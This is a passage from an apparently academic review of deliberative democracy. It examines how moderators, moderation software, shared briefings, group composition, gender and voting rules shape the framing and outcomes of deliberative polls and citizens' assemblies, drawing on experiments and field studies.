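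A change in procedure had almost as much effect as a partisan moderator. Some groups followed a rule that limited turns to one minute and let everyone speak before anyone spoke twice. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the second, so the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, organizers can influence a vote with a rule that favors neither side and most people would consider fair. The rule may also have improved the discussion by giving the minority a chance to be heard.

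Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. A 2006 study by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, which Spada and Vreeland review, analyzed a national deliberation about economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. Differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and participants' opinions moved toward those of their moderators. The researchers recorded the moderators' opinions a week after the event, so the discussions could have influenced the moderators, but the researchers thought this unlikely. In a 2009 experiment by Farrar and colleagues, by contrast, groups with active moderators and groups with passive ones reached similar policy views when none of the moderators expressed an opinion.

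Moderators of deliberative polls should therefore have much less influence than the Yale moderators, provided they follow their training. But the Yale scripts recommended an option, and such a recommendation is easy to recognize and forbid. A moderator who never expresses a preference can still maintain the organizers' frame by treating other concerns as digressions and bringing the group back to the agenda. Experiments on partisan moderators don't measure this. Spada and Vreeland suggest that researchers could use the same inexpensive design to test information packages and framing messages, which would test frame substitution more directly.

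### Moderation by software

Automated moderation removes the risk that a moderator will nod and seem to agree with a speaker. Gelauff and colleagues built the Stanford platform, which uses recorded prompts and an on-screen agenda to do much of a human facilitator's work. The software follows much the same rules as a trained moderator, offering no opinions or outside information and leaving false statements uncorrected.

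In a Finnish trial with 671 participants (Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*), researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. A trial in Nepal mostly supported this result under more difficult technical conditions. The results suggest that a neutral human moderator is not responsible for most opinion change. They do not show that the opinions were free of the organizers' frame, because the trial compared ways of moderating, not different briefings. If most of the change came from the briefing material, replacing the moderator should make little difference.

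Software can also make the organizers' text more prominent. The platform displays only arguments that the organizers have vetted, and they usually choose the order of the arguments and which ones participants can see without clicking. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone receives a nudge. Nudges that mention a neglected argument are useful when a group has ignored one side, but the argument comes from the organizers' list, so the software can't suggest a frame that the list leaves out.

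Nudges of this kind may matter most in quiet groups. The British think tank Demos tried both human facilitators and self-facilitated discussions with nudges among 41 residents of Camden, London, discussing adult social care. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that 83 to 93% of participants across the self-facilitated sessions said they had opportunities to share their views. But there were many silences, and several people found discussions of only 10 to 15 minutes too long. A human facilitator could respond to a silence by asking what the agenda has missed. Stanford's organizers could write an automated nudge with the same question, but a nudge that quotes the briefing encourages people to continue within the briefing's frame.

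The platform can use AI to combine the groups' questions for the experts. Each group typically selects two questions, and an algorithm chooses a set to represent the clusters of similar questions from all the groups. Depending on the settings, the experts receive either participants' own questions or new ones written by AI. This saves time and should reduce repetition. However, a question that challenges the whole frame might come from only one group and belong to no cluster, or the AI might reword it to resemble more common questions. Organizers could guard against this by publishing all the submitted questions beside the final set, so that anyone could see which were left out or reworded.

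Gelauff and colleagues also see a role for AI in drafting agendas, which human experts would then check. This would speed up preparation, but the experts could miss a shared premise as easily as any other reviewer. Blue and Dale argue that no input into a deliberative forum is neutral and that organizers should offer a range of frames from the start. Barisione likewise recommends building in counter-frames. On this view, a human or automated check for neutral wording is useful but doesn't address the main problem.

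The same software would make it much easier to compare two briefings, because organizers already set up many identical rooms at once. In October 2025, more than 3,000 people in the United States used the platform to discuss civil rights and responsibilities in 682 rooms. With that many participants, the margin of error on B would be about ±4 percentage points, assuming everyone completed the final survey and people in the same room influenced one another only modestly. The platform can already randomize the order of arguments within the lists for and against a proposal. Randomizing the order could show whether it affects opinions, but testing the frame would also require changing what the lists contain.

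## Whether groups given the same material reach the same view

A deliberative poll assigns its participants at random to small groups and gives every group the same briefing, so comparing the groups can help to show where a frame came from. If the groups end far apart, the cause was probably something within them, such as a persuasive member or an early remark that settled what the issue was about. If they all move the same way, the cause is something they share, which could be good arguments or the framing of the briefing or of the expert panels that all the groups attend together.

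Most research on such groups is about whether discussion makes people more extreme. Group polarization is the tendency of group members to move further in the direction they already leaned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two main reasons for it: members of a like-minded group hear few arguments against their own side, and they want to fit in with the majority.

### Measuring movement

Luskin and colleagues put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1 and define two measures for each group. If the standard deviation of the members' attitudes is s₁ before discussion and s₂ afterward, homogenization is

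H = s₁ − s₂,

which is positive when members become more alike. If the group's average attitude is m₁ before and m₂ afterward, polarization is

P = (m₂ − m₁) × S,

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of .5 and −1 if it started below. A positive P means that the group moved toward the nearer extreme. A negative P, which they call moderation, means that it moved the other way. Neither measure compares one room with another, which requires a third figure, the difference between the rooms' averages.

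In an invented example, two rooms of four people each start with attitudes of .5, .6, .8 and .9, averaging .7. A room that moves up finishes at .8, .9, .9 and 1, and a room that moves down finishes at .4, .5, .5 and .6.

| | Room 1 average | Room 2 average | Mean H | Mean P | Difference between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms move apart | .9 | .5 | .09 | 0 | .4 |
| Both move up | .9 | .9 | .09 | .2 | 0 |
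| Both move down | .5 | .5 | .09 | −.2 | 0 |

When the two groups move apart, one polarizes and the other moderates, so the average P is zero even though the result now depends heavily on which group a person happened to join. When both groups move in the same direction, the sign of P depends only on that direction. H is the same in every row.

Real groups also differ by chance. If individual attitudes on a 0-to-1 scale have a standard deviation of .25 and each group has 15 randomly assigned members, the group averages will have a standard deviation of about .065 (.25/√15) before anyone speaks. Chance could therefore easily explain why two groups finish a tenth of the scale apart. A spread clearly larger than .065 after discussion would be evidence that members were influenced by what happened in their own group.

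### Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland

The best-known evidence of polarization comes from Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They brought together 63 Colorado citizens, in separate groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. In an earlier version of the paper (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006), they also reported that members of each group came to agree more with one another, while the division between the two cities grew.

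This is a small study, but it shows how discussion can strengthen people's existing view of an issue when everyone in the group holds much the same one. It doesn't show that similar groups reach different views by chance, because the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups disagreed before they started.

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, tested whether the procedures of a mini-public would prevent this. They surveyed a random sample of people around Turku, Finland, on immigration, and combined 14 questions into a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They excluded people near the middle and invited some of the rest to a one-day event in spring 2012. The 207 who came formed 26 groups, most with eight members: five groups of restrictive people, ten of permissive people, and 11 with both. Everyone saw the same short factual briefing.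 Each group had a moderator and written rules about respecting others and giving reasons, and members answered the survey again individually at the end. A control group of 369 people answered the surveys without attending.

The table compares the average change among participants with the change among control respondents who had started on the same side.

| Participants | Score before | Change | Change in control group | Difference |
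|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 5.05 | +0.67 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive, mixed groups | 4.33 | +1.80 | +0.50 | +1.30 |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 10.44 | +0.29 | −0.51 | +0.80 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 9.95 | −0.06 | −0.51 | +0.45 |

The published article, *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), reports as its main finding that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. This is less impressive because people with similar attitudes in the control group, who took part in no discussion, moved almost as far. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys had made them think about immigration, but regression to the mean would also explain the change. The researchers had chosen people for their strong answers to the first survey, and some of them would have given milder answers on another day.

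The same comparison makes the permissive groups look more polarized. Their average rose by only 0.29, but the control group suggests it would otherwise have fallen by about half a point. So the Finnish procedures seem to have prevented polarization among restrictive people but not among permissive ones. The comparison is rough, since more than half of the restrictive people who were invited didn't come, and those who did were more moderate.

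Of the 26 groups, 20 moved in the permissive direction. If each group had been equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This suggests a shared cause, although regression to the mean could account for some of the movement in the restrictive groups. The briefing is one possible cause, since participants' scores on immigration questions rose from 43% to 63%, by similar amounts in every kind of group, and the gains came on questions that the briefing had covered. But people who learned more did not change their attitudes more, and the groups didn't take their agenda from the briefing, because each began by having every member propose a theme. Permissive arguments may have been better, or people may have been embarrassed to voice restrictive ones to a moderator.

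Restrictive participants whose group included an immigrant moved an estimated 0.80 points further toward permissive views than other restrictive participants did. Everyone had seen the same slides, so unless the difference is due to chance, it must come from who was in the group.

### Mixed groups in deliberative polls

In the Yale Law Journal, Sunstein (2000) accepted that the groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize. Luskin and colleagues later tested this with 21 polls in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had either 372 or 397 small groups in total, as the paper gives both figures. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave 2,601 cases.

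The average polarization score (P) was −.022, and groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45% of cases, so moderation was slightly more common than polarization. The average convergence score (H) was .013, and attitudes converged in about 60% of cases. Both effects are tiny. In a group of 20, if only five people moved a tenth of the scale toward the midpoint, the average P would be −.025.

Even the slight convergence may have little to do with discussion. Luskin and colleagues use the example of a group that starts with a standard deviation of .245, for which an H of .013 means the variance falls by about 10%. Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinion also fell by about 6 or 7% in control groups who received no briefing and had no discussion. They measured variance across all respondents rather than within rooms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people evidently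 converge a little just from answering a survey twice.

Participants' attitudes did change, despite the near-zero averages. Individuals moved by .203 on average, and the average attitude in a group moved by .092. If 15 people each moved about .2 in random directions, their average would typically shift by only around .05, so members of the same group tended to move together. A briefing or an argument could have moved every group in the same direction, or different groups could have moved in different directions. H and P don't distinguish between these possibilities.

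America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll, produced much larger changes in a different kind of polarization, the distance between political parties. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), reports that more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals. They moved closer on 22 of those, and on 19 the movement was statistically significant.

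Republicans and Democrats could have moved closer because they heard each other's reasons, or because both adopted the same account of the problem. For example, Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and they learned that undocumented immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. These facts gave them a good reason to change their minds, but only within a frame about costs and crime. They don't address the objection that people who entered illegally shouldn't be allowed to stay ahead of those who applied.

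The effect may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation of political attitudes as a short-run effect, and one of its questions for students is based on the premise that participants later went back to their old views. They might well have done so whether they had been swayed by a frame they met for only one weekend or by a good argument they later half forgot. In Finland, by contrast, members of the like-minded restrictive groups had become slightly more permissive still when researchers surveyed them again three weeks later.

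### Reordering and disagreement online

Averages and variances also don't show changes in who agrees with whom, so Goyal and colleagues looked at whether the rank order of participants' views changed. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of respondents who keep their order from one survey to the next minus the share who reverse it. If everyone moved up by the same amount, τ would be 1. They take low values as a sign that people reconsidered their views individually rather than all drifting together.

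In the first of the two online polls, which had 2,069 small groups in 32 countries, the median τ was .248 among people who deliberated and .296 in the control group. In the second, with 792 groups, it was .327 and .385. This means that about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberation in the first poll, compared with 65% in the control group. In the second, the figures were 66% and 69%. The difference is consistent across questions but small. Most of the reordering happened even when people only answered the same questions again, without deliberating.

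A new frame could also change which people are more supportive. Suppose a woman cares a great deal about free speech but lives on the route of the planned Klan rally, and her brother cares little about speech and lives across town. When the issue is speech, she supports the rally more than he does. When a briefing presents it as a safety issue, she opposes the rally and he is indifferent, so their order has reversed even though neither has weighed speech against safety.

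Disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. In the first poll, the variance of opinion grew on 39% of questions among people who deliberated, compared with 3% in the control group. In the second, it grew on 9%, compared with 2%. This is evidence against the idea that deliberation moves everyone toward a single view. It is weaker evidence against frame substitution, because people who agree on what an issue is about can still disagree more sharply about what to do.

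Goyal and colleagues' third event comes closest to a direct comparison of rooms. There they scored the statements in each room from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favor). Their model predicts that opinion would shift by 0.8 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, in a room where the average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive than in one where it was neutral. Rooms given the same materials therefore moved differently, in line with what their members said. The briefing's effect on individual members may still explain part of the pattern.

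### Why some groups polarize and others don't

The most obvious difference is that everyone in the Colorado groups came from the same side of a political divide, while random assignment in deliberative polls usually puts people with opposing views in the same room. Mixed groups had the same advantage in the laboratory experiments on framing. In Finland, too, people with restrictive views moved further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. However, those in the mixed groups happened to start out more restrictive, and by the end of the day the two sets of participants did not differ significantly.

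Moderators and ground rules may also help, but the Finnish experiment can't show this because every group had them. A researcher would need to run like-minded groups with and without a moderator, and with and without a briefing, to learn which of these matters.

Luskin and colleagues put more weight on the absence of a joint decision in deliberative polls. Even a majority decision gives people a reason to side with whichever view seems to be winning, and a show of hands halfway through lets them see which view that is. Deliberative polls also discourage members from announcing which policy they favor, though not from saying what they think its consequences would be. This explanation is plausible, but Luskin and colleagues acknowledge there is little systematic evidence about individual design features. If they are right, their reassuring results don't extend to citizens' juries and assemblies.

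Polarization is also not obviously a bad sign. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, studied a Finnish experiment on immigration and found that people who became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or emotional profile from those who became more moderate. A person who leaned toward a policy for poor reasons may support it more strongly after hearing good ones.

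### A frame that leaves no trace of polarization

Luskin and colleagues treat the absence of polarization as a sign that participants weighed the merits. They argue that before deliberation, partisan media and social inequality push some opinions toward the extremes, while ignorance and inattention keep others near the middle. Careful thought should undo both distortions, so groups should move toward the nearer extreme about half the time. If conformity caused the changes in opinion, groups should move that way much more often.

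The results are good evidence against conformity of that kind. But a briefing's frame would also produce movement toward the nearer extreme about half the time if the positions it favored started out unpopular as often as popular. In Tomorrow's Europe, one of the 21 polls, the 24-point fall in opposition on the retirement age counts, taken alone, as moderation. P would therefore be negative whether the briefing's economic frame or better arguments caused it.

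Sunstein attributes the lack of polarization in Fishkin's groups to the materials organizers present on each issue, which include competing claims about facts and values. If he is right, the briefing protects participants from the slant of their own small group by giving every group the same starting point. A shared briefing protects them best when it strongly influences what they discuss, but a frame in the briefing would also do the most damage then.

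Large differences between rooms would suggest that the organizers' frame had not dominated the discussions, but also that the poll's result depended on who sat with whom. A government could then hardly treat the result as what the public thinks on reflection. Organizers know which room each participant joined, so they could publish every room's average before and after the event alongside the overall result. If opposition to later retirement fell by a similar amount in nearly every room, a few persuasive participants would be an unlikely explanation, and critics would have a stronger reason to ask for a second briefing with a different frame.

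## How status, gender and voting rules decide whose framing prevails

Groups with the same briefing can still discuss different things, because they depend on their members to raise whatever the briefing leaves out. A counter-frame can affect the result only if someone voices it and others take it up. People with less status may find it harder to voice one and to get others to take it up, and the rule for turning members' views into a group decision can reduce or increase this disadvantage.

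### Who speaks

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012). The researchers put 470 students and local residents into 94 groups of five, in a small town on the Atlantic coast and a city in the Mountain West. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimity.

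Participants knew they would earn money from a task, but not that it would be correcting spelling errors, so they couldn't tell whether they would be good at it. Before starting the task, each group had to choose the "most just" way to redistribute its members' earnings, as a rule for society as well as for itself. The options ranged from letting everyone keep what they earned to sharing everything equally, and included guaranteed minimum incomes. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and then voted by secret ballot.

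In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20%. The table shows the average share for each man and each woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: men | Majority rule: women | Gap | Unanimity: men | Unanimity: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 20.5 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 16.6 | 5.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 6.7 |
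| 4 | 18.3 | 20.4 | −2.1 | 28.9 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Men talked more in seven of the eight conditions. The gap was statistically significant in groups with one, two or three women under majority rule, and in groups with three or four women under unanimity.

Karpowitz and colleagues argue that unanimity helps women when they are few because every member has a veto, so the others have a reason to find out what even a lone woman thinks. Majority rule gives the larger group more power, which helps women when they are many. But unanimity also gives a veto to a lone man, whose share of the talking rises from 18.3% under majority rule to 28.9%. The researchers suggest that women in the minority treat the veto as a reason to contribute something, while men treat it as a reason to contribute as much as they can. Under unanimity, women's share hardly varies with their numbers, and the gap grows because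 men talk more.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the result in any one condition, because each condition had only 6 to 10 groups. In a regression on all 64 mixed groups, each additional woman narrowed the gap by 4.1 percentage points under majority rule and widened it by 2.8 under unanimity. The difference between those effects, 6.9 points, has a standard error of 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in women's and men's views on redistribution didn't explain it either.

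Karpowitz and colleagues therefore recommend unanimity when men outnumber women and majority rule when women are a large majority. The second recommendation depends heavily on the groups with four women, because under majority rule the gap was as large with three women as with one. The first is also less certain than it sounds. With two women, the gap was 4.0 points under unanimity and 5.6 under majority rule, a practically negligible difference with so few groups.

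### Interruptions and influence

After the discussion, members privately named the most influential person in their group. People who had talked more received more votes. The table shows how often a woman won or tied for the most votes, and roughly how often that would have happened if every member had had the same chance.

| Women in the group | Rule | A woman came first | Expected if all were equally likely |
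|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Majority | 13% | 29% |
| 1 or 2 | Unanimity | 25% | 28% |
| 3 or 4 | Majority | 73% | 71% |
| 3 or 4 | Unanimity | 53% | 69% |

Women came first about as often as expected from their share of the group when they were few under unanimity or many under majority rule, and less often otherwise. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 17 groups, so the 13% represents two groups and the 25% represents four. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59% of the effect on influence. But they did not randomize speaking time, and some groups may have given more of it to people they already considered influential.

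Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, examined interruptions in the same discussions. They classed an interruption as positive if it supported or completed the speaker's point, and as negative if it raised an objection or changed the subject without acknowledging the point. Under majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative in groups with the fewest women, compared with less than 20% in groups with the most. Under unanimity, the number of women made no difference. Neither the voting rule nor the gender mix clearly affected the proportion of negative interruptions that men received.

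In one majority-rule group with two women, a man said he talked too much and offered a woman the floor, then interrupted her three times in less than half a minute. When women were in the minority under majority rule, they received supportive interruptions at only 40% of the rate of the men in their groups.

Coders often disagreed about which interruptions were negative. Their reliability score was .53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Coding errors would normally weaken a pattern rather than create one, as long as the coders made the same mistakes about women as about men.

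Interruptions probably hinder counter-frames more than counter-arguments. When a group is discussing what an income floor would cost, a member can dispute the figure in a few words. But if she thinks the group should be discussing what children need, she first has to explain why that matters to the decision, which gives others more time to interrupt her.

### Whose concerns the group takes up

In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert used the transcripts to count words about children, families, the poor and the needy, because American women are more likely than men to name poverty and children's issues as national problems. For comparison, they counted words about taxes and salaries, which men tend to emphasize.

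Under majority rule, women used 6.3 of these "care" words per 1,000 when they were in the minority and about 15 when they were in the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in both cases. When women were in the minority, a woman was the first to mention a care topic 6% of the time under majority rule and 31% of the time under unanimity. Under majority rule, the only woman in a group was never the first to mention one.

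Unanimity therefore made women in the minority more likely to raise these concerns, but it didn't make men more likely to adopt them. Mendelberg and colleagues found that among women in the minority, the ratio of care words to financial words was 0.44 under majority rule and 2.05 under unanimity. Among the men in the same groups, it was 1.19 and 1.20. The groups' overall ratio was somewhat higher under unanimity (1.45 compared with 1.04), but the difference could be due to chance. Some members can raise a counter-frame more often without changing how the rest of the group talks.

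Under majority rule, men talked more about children when their group included more women. In groups with one woman, 19% of men mentioned children and 69% mentioned salaries. In groups with four women, 62% mentioned children and 50% mentioned salaries, but those figures come from only eight men.

Word counts are a rough measure of framing. A group can mention the poor repeatedly while discussing only how much it would cost to help them, and about 80% of the passages containing care words were neutral in tone. Still, a group that never mentions children probably isn't framing redistribution around children's needs.

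Under majority rule, groups where women outnumbered men also set an income floor $3,580 a year higher than groups where men outnumbered women, but under unanimity the two did not reliably differ. All-female groups were the most generous under both rules, with average floors well above $30,000.

Mendelberg and colleagues attribute the higher floor to women's greater authority in the discussion, but voting alone could produce the same pattern. If women tended to prefer a higher floor, a female majority could vote for one under majority rule, while under unanimity a single man could block it. The researchers adjusted for the number of liberals in each group, and gender and liberalism were only weakly related in their sample, which makes the voting explanation less likely. But liberalism is an imperfect guide to the floor someone wants, so the discussion may still have had little effect on the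 groups' choices.

They also report that speaking up could backfire. Where women were in the minority under majority rule, groups chose lower floors when the women talked more about care relative to money. If the talk caused the lower floors, a low-status speaker could damage a frame by being the one to introduce it. But this analysis included only 25 majority-rule groups, and the women chose their own topics, so they may have talked more about the poor because their group was already leaning toward a low floor.

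### Juries, school boards and village assemblies

Older evidence about status comes from research on juries. Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins (1957), in *Social Status in Jury Deliberations*, found that men and people in higher-status occupations talked more in mock juries and had more influence. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington studied the decision rule in *Inside the Jury* (1983). Karpowitz and colleagues report that mock jurors changed their views more during discussion under unanimity than under majority rule. A jury that needs only a majority can stop once it has one, without answering the jurors who still disagree. Unanimity prevents this, but it can also put pressure on the last few to give in, so more opinion change doesn't show that the minority's account of the case received a better hearing.

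*Why women's numbers elevate women's influence, and when they do not* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Mattioli, 2015) reports a pattern like the experiment's in the minutes of American school boards, which decided by majority. Its estimates imply that women take about 13% of speaking turns when they hold 20% of a board's seats, and 40% when they hold half. Their share of the turns doesn't match their share of the seats until they hold about 70%. In a fifth of the meetings where men outnumbered women, the minutes recorded no woman speaking.

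For comparison, Karpowitz and colleagues reanalyzed Katherine Cramer Walsh's data on civic groups in Wisconsin and Illinois that discussed race. These groups made no formal decision, but members were instructed to listen carefully and not to monopolize the conversation. Women came closest to an equal share of the conversation when there were few of them, as they had under the unanimity rule in the experiment. This fits the theory, although a school board and a discussion group about race differ in much more than their rules.

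New England town meetings fit this pattern less well. They usually decide by majority vote, yet Frank Bryan found that women made up a smaller share of the speakers at meetings where they made up a larger share of those attending. Mendelberg and colleagues quote him as saying that after 30 years of research he was still "stumped" about what predicts women's involvement. The number of women and the voting rule probably matter less in an open meeting, where most people never speak, than in a group of five.

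*Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) analyses transcripts of village assemblies in rural Tamil Nadu, India. Women were less likely than men to speak, to set the agenda and to get a relevant response from officials. Quotas for women on village councils had little effect on whether women spoke, but made officials more likely to respond to them. The status of listeners may therefore matter even when it doesn't change how much women speak. In a mini-public, the closest equivalent to these officials is probably the facilitators and experts, who can respond to a remark or ignore it.

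### Joint statements and secret ballots

In the income experiment, the ballot was secret under both rules, so a group could fail to reach unanimity without learning who had held out. Citizens' juries often write a joint statement, which gives dissenters less protection. A juror who thinks the draft misdescribes the problem has to object in front of everyone, including its drafters. On a secret ballot she can vote as she likes, but only on the question as the organizers worded it. Jurors could redefine the problem in a joint statement if someone with her view has enough influence over the drafting.

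*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) compared the two procedures in a Finnish experiment. O'Flynn and Sood draw on it for evidence about participation. Women reported being less active than men, but Setälä and her coauthors thought the women might have understated their contributions. A transcript would be better evidence, particularly if it recorded who proposed each sentence of the joint statement.

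A citizens' assembly would find it difficult to match its voting rule to its gender mix, as Karpowitz and colleagues recommend. An assembly that is half women uses one rule for its final vote, but the number of women varies between its discussion tables. If organizers seated members at random in groups of eight, about one table in seven would have two women or fewer. They could balance the tables instead, but the experiment's groups had five people, so none were evenly split. The experiment also included only non-Hispanic white participants. Members of small ethnic minorities will be few at almost every table, and whether unanimity would help them as it seems to help women is untested. Unanimity would also help powerful people who are outnumbered, such as a single landlord at a table of tenants.

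### Why deliberative polls look more equal

Results from deliberative polls, which have trained moderators, are more reassuring. In a 2009 study of two online polls, which O'Flynn and Sood review, Alice Siu found that women and less educated people spoke less. Once she adjusted for how much participants already knew and some other characteristics, social background no longer predicted speaking time.

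The adjustment helps explain the gap, but if less educated people speak less because they know less about the policy, the others still hear less from them. O'Flynn and Sood also report that knowledgeable participants spoke far more than the rest, and that many people hardly spoke. Knowledgeable participants may give more accurate arguments, but they can't be relied on to raise what less informed participants care about. Averages may also hide groups in which a minority had too few members to feel confident. In the laboratory experiment, women under majority rule fared worst in such groups.

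Luskin and colleagues tested whether advantaged members pull their groups toward their own views, using the same 21 deliberative polls in which they had looked for group polarization. They call such a pull domination. With m₁ and m₂ again as a group's average attitudes before and after discussion, domination is

D = (m₂ − m₁) × R,

where R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. A positive D means that the group moved toward the advantaged members' original position. The researchers calculated it separately for men, people with more education and people with higher incomes, and then for people with all three advantages.

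The average D, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .008 for gender, −.013 for education, less than .0005 for income and −.015 for all three combined. Groups moved toward the advantaged members in only 45 to 49% of cases. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move toward each other, with the advantaged moving slightly further. This is good evidence that men, graduates and the well-off don't routinely win over the rest of the group.

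A small D does not rule out a modest pull, because even complete domination would produce a small D when the two sides start close together. In a group of 15 people whose attitudes have a standard deviation of .25, the average man and the average woman will typically start about .1 apart by chance alone. If every woman then adopted the men's average position and the men didn't move, the group's average would shift by about .05. The observed .008 for gender is roughly a sixth of that. The figure for education is negative, so it shows no sign of a pull toward people with more schooling.

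D also measures attitudes to a policy, not the frame people use to judge it. Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women, and before discussion the men average .7 in support of a minimum income and the women .5. The men do most of the talking and frame the issue as one of cost, and everyone finishes at .4. The group's average has fallen from .6 to .4, away from the men's starting point, so D is −.2. A negative value indicates the opposite of domination, even though the men's frame decided the result. Luskin and colleagues state that D measures attitude change, not inequality in the discussion.

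Moderation may still explain part of the difference between the polls and the experiment, since moderators are supposed to draw out quiet participants. But Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often focus on airing a range of views rather than on equal speaking time, and tend not to consider gender. Poll participants also don't have to reach a group decision, which may matter here, as it may for polarization.

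Researchers could separate these explanations with the kind of data they already collect. Participants in the income experiment answered questions about their views before and after talking, so researchers might be able to calculate D for groups with no moderator. If it were also close to zero, the polls' reassuring result would be little evidence about the effect of moderation. Researchers could also search the transcripts of online deliberative polls for the first person to raise each concern and check whether others took it up. That would come closer to measuring influence over the frame than speaking time or D.

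### The critics' objections

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that some kinds of people routinely speak more than others in deliberative settings, so "participation isn't equal, and one democratic standard has fallen". She expected groups to disregard what women and other disadvantaged people said, and wanted more room for testimony, in which people give their own perspective without having to argue for a shared conclusion.

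The experiment supports her description of the problem but not the view that it is unavoidable, since the gap in speaking time nearly disappeared in some conditions. The domination results also count against the fear that disadvantaged people usually adopt their superiors' opinions. Neither finding fully answers her complaint that disadvantaged people are disregarded, because women in the minority talked more about care under unanimity, but the men in their groups talked about much the same things as they would have otherwise.

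Iris Marion Young's first objection, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), was that deliberation favors people who speak in an orderly, dispassionate way. She wanted it to recognize storytelling and rhetoric as well. Facilitators can do this fairly easily by treating a member's account of losing her benefits as evidence rather than a digression. But one vivid story can displace better evidence about how many people are in the same position, so other participants still need to be able to question what it shows.

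Young's later article, *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), raises a harder problem. Even when everyone can speak, they may all share assumptions that come from an unequal society, and then agree on terms that nobody thinks to question. Dividing speaking time equally would not fix this, because the quieter members would have no counter-frame to voice. Young's activist therefore has reason to protest outside the meeting instead of joining it. Defenders of mini-publics can reply that protest and deliberation can work together, as when the French climate convention's question included social justice after the Yellow Vest protests, though even there the challenge to the frame began outside the convention.

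Some organizers are now trying to address these objections in how they design assemblies. EU-CIEMBLY, a project funded by the European Union, warns in a policy brief that recruiting a diverse membership can leave existing power structures in place. It focuses particularly on people who face several disadvantages at once, such as disabled migrants. According to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), the project's facilitators learn to value different ways of communicating, to notice power within the group and to examine their own part in it. The policy brief also recommends childcare, transport, digital training and regular checks on whether members can take part fully.

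The project is testing different approaches in three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, where the pilot ended in early 2026, the affected communities helped shape the agenda from the start. A national pilot focuses on recruitment and content. A third, cross-border pilot brings together people deeply affected by insecure housing to discuss it among themselves.

Unlike turn-taking rules, the Colchester approach could introduce a counter-frame before the organizers have settled on their own. But the residents who help with the agenda become organizers themselves, and other members may find that agenda just as hard to change. The income experiment gives the housing pilot some support, since women talked longer in all-female groups than in groups where they only outnumbered men. A separate group gives people time to work out how they see an issue without having to defend themselves against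 anyone of higher status. But its members may share a frame too, and their conclusions can serve as a counter-frame only for outsiders who hear them. CORDIS describes the pilots' methods but gives no figures on who spoke or whose concerns the members adopted, so judging whether the new facilitation works would require recordings of the discussions.

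## When participants change the question themselves

Giving quieter members more time to speak helps little if the official question excludes what they want to say. Letting participants change the question, the evidence or the ballot is a more direct remedy. If members of the panel on the Klan rally can ask whether the city should restrict the rally at all, they no longer have to argue within the organizers' account of the issue.

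Besides permission to change the question, members need time to notice what it leaves out and to study what is missing. They need the right to call witnesses so that they don't have to vote without evidence, as members of the British climate assembly did on an earlier target. They need control over the ballot or the final report so that they can record a conclusion the organizers didn't expect. They also need to see rival definitions of the problem early, since people who have all read the same account often fail to think of another.

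### The Bloomfield Track jury

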